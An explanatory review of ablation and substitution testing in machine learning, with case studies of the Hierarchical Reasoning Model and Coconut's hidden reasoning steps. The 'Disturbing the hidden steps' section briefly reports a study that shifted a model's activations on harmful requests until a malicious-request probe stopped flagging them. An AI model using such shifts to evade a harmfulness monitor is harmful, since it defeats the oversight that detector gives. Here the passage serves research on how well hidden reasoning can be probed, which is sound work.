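# Testing whether a specific component caused a machine-learning pipeline's success

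## What it means for one component to cause a pipeline's success

A machine-learning pipeline is the whole procedure that produces a result: the data, the prompts, the model, the training, any search over candidate answers, and the scoring. Researchers who publish a new pipeline usually present one part of it, the featured component, as the reason for its success. This might be a new network design, a new way of training, or a tool that reads a model's internals. When the pipeline beats its rivals, readers tend to credit the featured component. But the rivals nearly always differ in other ways too, such as having less data, worse prompts, or less careful tuning, and nobody can tell from the score alone which difference produced the win. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes the typical new method as a bundle. If 90% of the bundle's gain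 comes from a well-tuned standard method inside it, the new part contributes little.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to improve the program's outputs. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Its input and output consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers repeatedly combines information from different positions in the text. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

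### Three questions that are easy to run together

"The new part caused the success" can mean several things. Someone who doubts it might be asking any of these:

- Would the pipeline have done worse without the part?
- Would a simpler part in the same place have done as well?
- Does the part work for the reason its authors give?

A pipeline may fail without a component even though a simpler substitute would work just as well. Even when a component outperforms every substitute tried, the proposed explanation for its advantage may be wrong.

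The explanation for why batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales activations during training, helps is in doubt. Its inventors said that it reduces "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in a network's activations as training goes on. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, objected that the inventors never specified how to measure this drift, and noted later work suggesting that the explanation may be wrong. By then other papers were repeating it as well known. These objections concern only the explanation, not whether batch normalization improves training.

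Which question matters depends on who is asking. An engineer with a working system mostly wants to know which components can be removed without breaking it. Anyone deciding whether to use an elaborate component should ask whether a simpler one would work as well. A paper's explanation of why the component works matters most to researchers who want to apply the idea elsewhere, because they will use it to predict where the idea will work next. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working.

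### Removing, replacing, and competing without

Researchers have a different test for each question.

**Component ablation** means removing or disabling one part of a pipeline, keeping the rest, and measuring the change in performance. It tests whether the pipeline would have done worse without that part. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought the term into the field from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, used the neuroscientists' word "lesion" for the same procedure and added that one can safely leave out a component that doesn't help.

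Ablations do reveal parts like that. *AblateCell* (2026) includes an ablation table for CPA, a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. Removing the model's combined internal representation raised its prediction error by 30%, and removing one of its training objectives raised it by 10%. Removing a classifier that trains in opposition to the rest of the model lowered the error by about 3%. Each figure is the largest change over several trials, so removing the classifier changed the error by no more than about 3% in any of its five trials.

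A common variant instead starts from a plain system and adds components one at a time. The credit each component receives can then depend on the order in which they are added, because its effect may depend on which others are already present.

**A substitution test** replaces the featured component with a simpler or uninformative one and keeps everything else the same, to check whether something simpler would have done as well. Suppose an ablation removes stage two of a pipeline, and stage three needs stage two's list of candidates. Stage three then has nothing to work on, and the score collapses. This shows that something has to produce candidates, but it is no evidence that the featured component's way of producing them is a good one. Krishnamachari gives the example of replacing a learned job scheduler with one that takes jobs in order of arrival, and regards such a swap as the most rigorous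 of the usual designs wherever a component has a natural simpler counterpart.

In everyday usage, "ablation" covers both removing a component and modifying it. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and found that 41% removed something while 59% modified it. So a reader who sees "our ablations confirm the importance of the module" needs to check what, if anything, replaced the module.

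In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, "ablation" also means switching off individual neurons or connections to see how much they matter, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. Setting their values to zero is the simplest method, but it can introduce disruptions that never occur when the network runs normally, and the results are noisy. Researchers therefore often insert the part's average value, or a value it took on some other input. Both methods substitute an uninformative part for the original, and they are preferred for much the same reason as in a pipeline, where leaving a gap can itself do damage.

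**An adversarial baseline** is a comparison method built to score as well as possible *without* whatever the featured component supposedly supplies. The term is not standard, but the idea is a stricter form of a familiar rule, which Krishnamachari states as comparing against the strongest reasonable alternative, not the easiest. Langley recommended a much weaker minimum, a "straw man" that always guesses the most common answer. If that already scores 90%, a learner that scores 91% has not achieved much.

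Comparing a pipeline with simpler rivals helps show whether a component works for the reason claimed. Lipton and Steinhardt discuss a reading-comprehension benchmark made up of questions about news passages. A close study found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. (The rest were ambiguous or contained errors.) Simpler networks and linear classifiers also outscored the complicated designs tried earlier. A high score on this benchmark is therefore very poor evidence that a system combines information from across a passage, because a system that never does so could answer most of the questions.

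If the rival matches the pipeline's score, that score no longer supports the proposed explanation for the pipeline's success. The explanation might still be correct, but it would need other evidence. A rival score well below the pipeline's does support the explanation, but only to the extent that someone tried hard to make the rival good.

### An invented example

Suppose a pipeline solves school mathematics problems. For each problem, a search tool picks three similar problems with worked solutions from a library, and a language model reads them before answering. The search tool, which was trained specifically for this purpose, is the featured component.

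| Version of the pipeline | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline, with the trained search tool | 70% |
| No search tool and no worked solutions | 55% |
| Ordinary keyword search in place of the trained tool | 69% |

The ablation gives 70 − 55 = 15 points. The authors could write, quite truthfully, that removing their tool costs 15 points, and many readers would conclude that the tool is worth 15 points. But keyword search recovers 69 − 55 = 14 of them. The place in the pipeline matters a great deal, because the model does much better when it sees some worked solutions. The particular tool earns about one point. On a benchmark of 500 problems that is five problems, few enough that a second run might erase the difference or reverse it. (All of this subtraction assumes that the three versions share the same model, prompts and computing budget.)

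A more extreme substitute would be worked solutions drawn from the library at random. If the pipeline still reached 69%, even keyword matching would be contributing nothing, and the benefit would come from seeing worked solutions of any sort.

Suppose the claim is that the tool helps because it finds problems that can be solved by the same method. Neither the 55% nor the 69% score shows whether this is true. An adversarial baseline would omit worked solutions and instead give the model the best possible written instructions on how to lay out the steps, check the arithmetic and format the answer. If this baseline also scored close to 70%, the scores would give no reason to think that the model was borrowing methods from the examples. It might simply have been losing marks for badly formatted answers, which the examples happened to fix.

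### How the complaint took shape

Langley was already recommending with-and-without comparisons in 1988. The best-known statement of the problem this addresses came in 2018, when Lipton and Steinhardt listed failure to identify the sources of empirical gains as one of four bad habits of machine-learning papers. They wrote that authors too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes just one change is responsible for the improvement. Readers then believe that all of the changes are necessary.

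A series of papers reported improvements over the LSTM, a 1997 network design for text and other sequences, and credited them to new architectures. Gábor Melis and colleagues then tuned the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the network) of all the contenders equally carefully, and the nearly unmodified LSTM performed best. The reported improvements had come mostly from better tuning rather than from the new architectures.

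*Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (Muralidhar, Muthiah and colleagues, 2021), which draws on experience of running machine-learning systems at a large bank, calls the same failure "bad credit assignment". In one of its examples, the task was to predict which customers would leave. Automated tuning of the same model raised F1, a score that penalises both missed leavers and false alarms, from 0.86 to 0.89, a gain at least as large as those many papers report for a new component.

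Lipton and Steinhardt did, however, call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. Researchers can also gain understanding in other ways, such as studying the errors a system makes or checking whether its performance holds up under changed conditions. And a drop of 15 points measures how much the score depends on a part, but doesn't explain what the part does.

They also conceded that ablation can take too much computing. The 2012 paper that set off the deep-learning boom, which presented a network for classifying ImageNet photographs, combined several techniques without ablating them, and several later proved unnecessary. The results were so important, and the experiments took so much computing, that waiting for ablations was perhaps not worth it. That defence is good when each ablation means repeating an enormous training run, but much weaker when the featured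 component is a prompt, a search procedure or an analysis tool, which a researcher can often swap out in an afternoon.

### Why the new part gets the credit

Some of the explanation is innocent. *Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) points out that most comparisons between methods appear in papers that introduce one of the methods, and that researchers usually know their own method far better than its competitors. They know which settings work well for it and may have chosen the benchmark with it in mind. The competitor gets its default settings and little attention, which unintentionally biases the comparison.

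Incentives have the same effect. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that peer review rewards technical novelty, which makes it hard to publish a paper that credits its results to better tuning of an old method, even when that explanation is true. Liu and Zhai (2026) provide some evidence that reviewers reward novelty in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. They looked at submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, from two years in which reviewers had to rate novelty explicitly, and selected the papers that reviewers agreed were most or least novel. Which group a paper belonged to correctly predicted acceptance or rejection in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Liu and Zhai deliberately selected the extremes. They also argue that reviewers' novelty ratings are influenced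 by their opinion of a paper's overall quality, so a low novelty rating may be a result of thinking the paper is bad as much as a reason for rejecting it.

Reviewers can also count simplicity against a paper. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) lists "This method is too simple" among lazy objections, and replies that simple solutions are preferable because they are less brittle and easier to deploy. An author who expects that objection has a reason not to run the substitution test, because it might show that the simple version was enough. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted the paper if the authors had done a *worse* job. A paper that reports one good idea and two that failed should be rated above one that bundles three ideas without ablations for the same total gain, even though the second looks like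 more work.

Abramovich and Chechik found that nearly half of the submissions to ICLR from 2023 to 2025 received at least one review that mentioned ablations. In a sample of 50 papers where a reviewer had suggested a specific missing ablation, researchers accepted the suggestion and acted on it in 41 cases. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), another of the field's main conferences, now state that originality does not require a new method and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. They also provide a separate category for negative results, but the result must contradict something that people widely believe. Showing that an obscure method's featured component does nothing would probably not qualify, so researchers have most reason to run these tests on methods that are already famous.

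## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: replacing the architecture with a plain transformer

Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It quickly became famous, and posts about it on X drew more than four million views. Much of the excitement was about its small size. HRM has 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while some language models have hundreds of billions. Yet Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that it outscored several well-known language models on a benchmark of abstract reasoning. They credited its brain-inspired architecture, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out the details.

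The benchmark was ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to mirror a pattern or to fill every closed shape with red. The solver then gets a new grid and two attempts to produce the output, which must be correct in every cell. Wang and colleagues reported 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. (ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives HRM's claim as 41%.) The ARC scores in this section date from 2025 unless marked otherwise. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model of HRM's kind had reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by September 2026.

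### What is in the pipeline

HRM reads a grid and predicts the whole output grid at once, without writing out any reasoning. Each of its two modules is a four-layer transformer with a state, meaning a block of activations that it carries from one step to the next. If L is the fast module's state, H the slow module's state and x the input, the steps are:

- L ← fast(L + H + x)
- H ← slow(H + L)

In one pass, HRM runs the fast step twice, then the slow step once, and repeats the sequence. After the pass, it produces its answer from H.

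HRM repeats this whole computation in an outer loop of up to 16 passes. Each pass produces a complete draft answer, and the next pass starts from the final states of the previous one. During training, a program compares each draft with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters before the next pass begins. HRM also learns a halting signal, which estimates whether to stop or continue refining the answer.

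The remaining parts concern the data. Wang and colleagues rotated, flipped, shifted and recoloured each task to make about 1,000 variants, which is called data augmentation. At test time HRM produces an answer for every variant, a program undoes the transformations on those answers, and the two most common results become the two attempts.

HRM receives the test grid with a puzzle identifier, a label for one variant of one task, instead of the task's example pairs. It has to learn during training which rule goes with which label, so the training data includes the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not the answers to their test grids.

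As a baseline for the hierarchy, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer of the same size, and HRM scored nearly twice as high on ARC-AGI-1. But by their own description, HRM added both the hierarchical modules and adaptive halting, so either change or both could have caused the gain.

The HRM paper also looked for signs of a brain-like hierarchy inside the trained network. The slow module scored 90 and the fast module 30 on a measure of how many independent directions a state varies in, a ratio similar to that in mouse cortex. An untrained copy showed no such gap. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. It would look the same whether or not the hierarchy was helping HRM solve puzzles.

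### ARC Prize's tests

In August 2025 ARC Prize published its own analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, led by Konstantin Schürholt of the laboratory Ndea. ARC Prize first tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks, where it scored 32%. This was nine points lower than on the public tasks, a drop on the high side of normal, but ARC Prize noted that a model overfitted to the public set might have scored 10% or less. So HRM did perform well for its size, but the reason was still unknown.

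In a substitution test, ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer with about the same number of parameters and left the rest of the pipeline, including the outer loop, unchanged. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two scored about the same with one pass through the outer loop. HRM moved ahead with more passes, but the gap narrowed again as the number of passes grew. ARC Prize also tried more and fewer fast and slow steps inside HRM, and every change from the original two of each made it perform worse.

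Going from one pass of the outer loop to two, which allows a single refinement, added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives the corresponding accuracies as 19% without the loop and 39% with it. It reports 35.7% for the transformer and 39.0% for HRM.

The HRM that scored 19% had both of its modules intact but no refinement. It did no better than the plain transformer that Wang and colleagues used as their baseline, which had scored 21%, whereas changing the loop alone doubled the HRM's score.

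Swapping the architecture showed only that the hierarchy was getting too much credit. By varying the other parts in the same way, ARC Prize also found that the loop was getting too little. Ablations are as useful for finding what to build on as for discrediting a featured component, and later researchers did build on the loop.

The loop raises HRM's score mainly through its effect on training, not by letting the model revise its answers at test time. ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 passes and then allowed it only one pass at test time. This model beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points, even though both did the same amount of computation on each test grid. Using the learned halting signal instead of a fixed 16 passes changed the score by only a few points.

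HRM normally trains on 960 tasks, 400 of which are the evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone, it scored 31% instead of 41%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns the particular tasks it will be tested on and gains only a little from training on others. The first part seems right, since HRM kept about three quarters of its score, but "only a little" is more debatable because the ten points it lost are about twice the hierarchy's lead over the transformer.

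HRM came close to its best score with 300 augmented variants per task, and within 4% of it with 30. Training on many variants mattered more than having many votes at the end.

### How much the swap can support

ARC Prize concluded that HRM's performance on ARC-AGI "is not an effect of the HRM architecture", while granting that the architecture gives a small benefit. Its comparison of HRM with a plain transformer has two weaknesses. It matched parameter counts but not compute, as ARC Prize pointed out, and it put an untuned transformer into a pipeline built around HRM.

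HRM may have done three times as much computation per pass as the transformer ARC Prize replaced it with. One pass of HRM runs a four-layer module six times, for a total of 24 layers of computation. The replacement would run only eight if it had the same shape as the eight-layer transformer that Wang and colleagues used for their own baseline of this size.

Both weaknesses put the transformer at a disadvantage, however. They would be serious if ARC Prize were arguing that the hierarchy is needed, because extra computing could then explain HRM's lead. For the claim that the hierarchy adds little they do no harm, since a tuned transformer with equal computing would probably have come closer still. (Matching computing is a general rule for fair controls, with complications that come up later.)

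The swap can't explain the remaining five-point lead. That lead amounts to 20 of the 400 public tasks, and a score near 40% on 400 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Luck, computing and the hierarchy could each account for some of the gap. The results suggest that the hierarchy was worth at most about five points in this pipeline, and possibly nothing.

The loop's contribution on ARC is less certain. Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained several of these models in one codebase, along with a control that has no recurrence, meaning it doesn't apply the same layers repeatedly. The control scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and HRM scored 40.3%, a gap of about seven points, whereas ARC Prize had found that the loop doubled the score. The control isn't ARC Prize's one-pass HRM, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a one-pass network can do better on ARC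 than the scores of 19% and 21% implied.

The figure of 27 million parameters excludes a table that stores 512 learned numbers for each of about 876,000 puzzle identifiers. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 448.7 million parameters in this table and 27.3 million in the rest of the network. HRM looks up only one row of the table for each puzzle, so it is still a small model to run. But much of what it learns about individual tasks has to go through the table, so it can't attempt a task whose identifier was absent from its training.

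### The same swap on Sudoku

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested the hierarchy on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with only 1,000 training examples. They removed the slow module and expanded the fast one from four layers to eight. The result was a flat network of about the same size that updated a single state at every step. It did as well as HRM or slightly better, and it finished in 1 hour 48 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM on the same type of chip.

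This answers the objection about compute for Sudoku, the only task the result covers, because the network without a hierarchy used less compute. Ge and colleagues present the result as training curves, so "slightly better" is hard to quantify. They call their flat network equivalent to a plain transformer, which is true of its layers but could mislead, because the network still ran repeatedly on its own state, as ARC Prize's transformer did.

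*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four networks of roughly its size. Two transformers that repeatedly update a single state, with no hierarchy, solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles, which is comparable to HRM. A transformer that makes one pass solved 0.4% at best. The scores of the two looped transformers are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of several saved versions of the network, chosen by its score on the same 500 puzzles. The first transformer's score fell from 51.4% to 25.4% after two more rounds of training. Even 25.4% is far above 0.4%, so the conclusion that a transformer needs repetition to solve these puzzles still holds. The claim that hierarchy makes no difference is less secure, because it depends on scores that are much closer together.

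### What the Tiny Recursive Model kept and dropped

Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung's Montréal laboratory, examined HRM's components in order to build a better model. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the outer loop, with its correction after every draft, as well as the augmentation, the identifiers and the voting. It also keeps two states, which Jolicoeur-Martineau describes more plainly as the current answer and working memory.

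The two separate modules are gone. A single two-layer network updates both states, which brings the network down to 7 million parameters on ARC. Jolicoeur-Martineau also dropped the biological argument and simplified the halting signal, which in HRM cost an extra pass at every training step. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, where HRM had 40.3%, and on Sudoku-Extreme the gain was much larger. The Sudoku ablations are the more informative ones:

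| Version, on Sudoku-Extreme | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Seven states in place of two | 77.6% |
| One state in place of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortened training signal | 56.5% |
| HRM itself | 55.0% |

Training a network involves tracing each error back through the steps that produced it. HRM goes back through only the last fast step and the last slow step. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem that applies when the states have settled to a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that HRM takes too few steps to settle, and TRM traces errors through a full cycle of seven steps. Restoring HRM's shortcut lowered TRM's score by 31 points, the biggest drop, though this part had attracted little attention. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also reports that HRM violates the fixed-point assumption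 in practice. HRM performed well anyway, so this is another case where a system works even though the stated justification for one of its parts fails.

TRM inherited HRM's dependence on identifiers. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a released version of TRM the wrong identifier for each puzzle, and its score fell from 40% to zero. This doesn't show that the identifiers deserve all the credit for TRM's score, because the network has no other information about which rule to apply.

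A substitution test would give the network the example pairs instead of puzzle identifiers. The HRM team told ARC Prize that it had compared the two earlier and found that identifiers worked significantly better on a dataset as small as ARC. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that voting over 1,000 variants raised the score from 29.25% to 40%. TRM scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its fourth. The small gain after the first step fits ARC Prize's result that refinement matters more in training than at test time.

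### Does anything of the hierarchy survive?

In the table's one-state row, reducing TRM to a single state lowered its score by 15.5 points. Something about having two states helped, which is evidence against the view that the hierarchy did nothing.

In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a simple one-state model that got more than 99% of its training puzzles right but only 52.5% to 57.4% of the test puzzles, so it was memorising. They argue that a slowly changing answer state prevents this, because the network can't push each new guess straight through to the output. They then built another one-state model in which some of the numbers change quickly and others slowly, and the answer comes only from the slow half. With the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation as TRM, it beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme and matched it on mazes.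 On this account, HRM's two speeds do help on small puzzle datasets, but by limiting memorisation rather than by having one module plan while another carries out the plan.

The benefit may not extend to language. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a fast and a slow state to a 730-million-parameter language model that reuses its layers, keeping parameters, compute and training data fixed. Scores rose by more than a point on three benchmarks and fell by more than a point on three others, one of which, a set of competition mathematics problems, dropped from 29.2% to 22.0%. However, *HRM-Text* (2026), which applies HRM to language, reports better performance than other recurrent designs. Huang and colleagues object that its comparisons also vary things such as the update rule, the depth or the amount of compute, the same problem that the original HRM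 baseline had.

Their test used a single module to update both states, so it doesn't show whether HRM's two separate modules would help a language model. For puzzles, Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared shared and separate modules with equal parameter counts. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, the separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, and the two performed almost equally on arithmetic.

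## Coconut: removing the hidden reasoning while keeping the training schedule

HRM works through a puzzle without writing anything down. Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") applies a similar idea to language models, which usually reason by writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought). In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) replaced the written steps with hidden ones and claimed that these let the model consider several lines of reasoning at once. But Coconut also has an unusual training schedule, and the schedule alone produces nearly all of the gain on the benchmark used to support that claim.

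### How the hidden steps work

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The last layer's activations at the most recent position are the hidden state. Normally the model uses the hidden state to choose the next token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. Coconut leaves out the choice of a token while it reasons:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens hidden reasoning.
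2. It feeds its latest hidden state straight back in as the next input, where an embedding would normally go.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times. Each repetition is one hidden step.
4. A closing marker returns it to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

A written step commits the model to particular words, but a hidden state doesn't have to correspond to any word, so in principle it could represent several possible next steps at once.

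Training starts from complete written solutions. In the next stage, one hidden step replaces the first written step of every solution. The stage after that replaces the first two written steps, and so on until no written reasoning is left. On arithmetic problems, two hidden steps replace each written one. Only the text after the hidden steps counts towards the training signal, so a hidden step doesn't have to reproduce the written step it replaced. Hao and colleagues adapted this schedule from iCoT, an earlier method that gradually deletes the written reasoning and puts nothing in its place.

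### The original claim

Hao and colleagues built a benchmark called ProsQA to test planning. Each problem lists rules about invented categories, such as "every shumpus is a rempus", and ends with a question such as whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. A chain of about four rules leads from Tom to the right option, no chain leads to the wrong one, and many other rules don't help answer the question. They also used GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers.

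The Coconut experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for the same model trained to write out its reasoning and 76.7% for one trained to answer directly. On GSM8k, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for direct answers.

Hao and colleagues attributed the ProsQA result to breadth-first search, which follows all the branches one link at a time instead of committing to one. To look for this search, they made Coconut switch back to text after one or two hidden steps and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next category. The probability was spread over several categories after one step and more concentrated after two. They called the search "a fundamental mechanism" behind the improvement. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily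 Interpretable?*, agree that the probabilities look like a tree search, but object that this doesn't show Coconut needs the search to solve ProsQA.

### Two changes in one method

Coconut differs from a model trained on written solutions in both the feedback of hidden states and the staged schedule. The original paper contains the controls needed to separate them. One is pause-as-thought, which keeps the schedule and the slots for hidden steps but fills the slots with a learned "pause" token. The input to each slot is then the same for every question, and no hidden state returns to the start of the network. Another variant keeps the feedback but trains at the final stage from the beginning. Together with a model that has pause tokens and no schedule, this gives all four combinations:

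| GPT-2 version | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feedback nor schedule | 75.9% | 16.4% |
| Feedback only | 76.1% | 14.4% |
| Schedule only (pause-as-thought) | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Both (Coconut) | 97.0% | 34.1% |

On ProsQA, the schedule adds about 21 points with or without the feedback. Adding the feedback to the schedule raises the score by 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500. Removing the slots also makes little difference. A model with the same schedule and no slots scored 95.5%, and iCoT scored 98.2%, slightly better than Coconut.

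On GSM8k, by contrast, the two changes interact. Feedback lowers the score by 2 points without the schedule but raises it by 10 with the schedule. Someone who added feedback first would credit the schedule with nearly 20 points and feedback with none. Someone who added the schedule first would credit it with 7.7 points and feedback with 10.

Hao and colleagues noticed that the simpler variants did well on the logic tasks, and suggested that computing capacity might not be what limits performance there. They didn't conclude that these results also cast doubt on the search explanation, although it was meant to explain performance on ProsQA, one of those tasks.

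### The controls repeated

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, retrained Coconut and pause-as-thought and added a control for the schedule. This "mixed stages" version keeps the feedback, but at each training step it has a 30% chance of using a stage other than the scheduled one. They trained each version from GPT-2 and from a Llama model with about a billion parameters, then deleted the slots at test time.

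| Version | ProsQA | Slots deleted | GSM8k | Slots deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2, pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama, Coconut | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama, pause-as-thought | 99.8% | 99.8% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama, mixed stages | 99.8% | 99.8% | 51.7% | 49.4% |

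The difference between Coconut and pause-as-thought isolates the effect of the feedback. On ProsQA, it is 2.6 points for GPT-2 and slightly negative for Llama. The 2.6 points are confounded by batch size, because the GPT-2 Coconut trained on batches of 256 examples and its control on batches of 128. The feedback does help with arithmetic, adding about 9 points on GSM8k for GPT-2 and 6 for Llama, similar to the 10 points in the original paper.

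Deleting the slots lowers Coconut's GSM8k score by 28 points with GPT-2 and 21 with Llama, at least three times the substitution test's estimate. Much of that drop probably comes from testing the model in a situation it never trained for. Without the slots, the GPT-2 version scored 7.7%, less than half of what Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained to answer directly. The Llama version of pause-as-thought lost 23 points without its slots, even though they had never received any feedback.

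Comparing Coconut with the mixed-stages version tests how much the order of the stages matters. Mixing the stages hardly changed accuracy on ProsQA, but on GSM8k it raised Llama's accuracy from 33.2% to 51.7%, close to the 53.3% of a Llama trained on written reasoning. The feedback made a far smaller difference. However, mixing the stages can also keep written solutions in the training data until the end, so the model may simply have stayed good at written reasoning. That would also explain why the GPT-2 version did better with its hidden steps deleted.

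Aswal and colleagues also repeated the test for breadth-first search on the GPT-2 models. After one slot, Coconut and pause-as-thought both ranked a correct category first on about 65% of questions. After four slots, Coconut did so on 93% and pause-as-thought on 97%. The mixed-stages model fell from 91% to 71%, even though it has the feedback and scored 96% on the task. These results don't rule out search, since pause-as-thought may be doing some kind of search within its layers. But the rise across slots isn't evidence that the feedback helps, because it appears without the feedback and can reverse with it.

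### Disturbing the hidden steps

Another way to test the hidden steps is to leave them in place and change their contents. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this with four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, after training them on a simpler logic benchmark to reason either in writing or in hidden steps.

In one experiment they gave the models harmful requests. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, to recognise malicious requests, and then shifted the activations until the probe stopped flagging them. GPT-4o judged whether the model's behaviour had changed as intended. For Llama 3 8B, shifting the written steps worked 50% of the time and shifting the hidden steps 5%. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were similar, at 12% and 10%. This is a weak test of reasoning, because there is no particular reason to expect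 hidden steps trained on logic puzzles to represent harmfulness. There were also only five hidden steps to shift, while a written solution usually has many more tokens.

Their swapping experiment is more informative. They gave each model the reasoning steps from a different question and measured its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when the steps were written, but went from 60.9% to 61.0% when they were hidden. The other three models lost 38 to 50 points with written steps and at most 3.4 with hidden ones.

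Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hidden steps are placeholders. But swapping them still changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, so they had some influence, though they didn't make the answers more accurate. The models had also learned their hidden steps on logic puzzles, not exam questions, so the result may reflect how badly the hidden steps transfer more than what they do on a task the model trained for.

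Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions where option C was correct 75% of the time, and C's share of its wrong answers rose from about 30% to about 70%. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, they added passages hinting at the correct answer to the training questions. The model then scored nearly 100% when a passage hinted at the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when the hint was wrong.

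These effects are large, but the experiment doesn't show that the hidden steps caused them, because it had no matched model trained on the same biased data with written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that on HotpotQA the shortcut errors jumped in the second round of training, when hidden steps were introduced. But that round also added more training on biased data. A version of pause-as-thought, or a model that kept writing its steps, would have separated these two possible causes.

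### Models that do depend on them

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that results depend heavily on where training starts. They fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut on ProsQA, and deleting the hidden steps lowered scores by at most one point. The fine-tuned models' leading candidate at the first hidden step was already the final answer, whereas models that wrote out their reasoning favoured the correct next category first and reached the answer at the end. The fine-tuned models seem to work out the answer while reading the question and then keep it through the hidden steps.

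They also trained small networks from scratch on a simplified ProsQA and got the opposite result. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with its hidden steps and 13.8% without them, and a twelve-layer one fell from 91.2% to 34.1%. The hidden steps also showed signs of holding several candidate categories at once, as Hao and colleagues had proposed. The size of the drop again calls for caution. If the simplified version still offers two options, 13.8% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the network without its hidden steps often failed to produce a usable answer.

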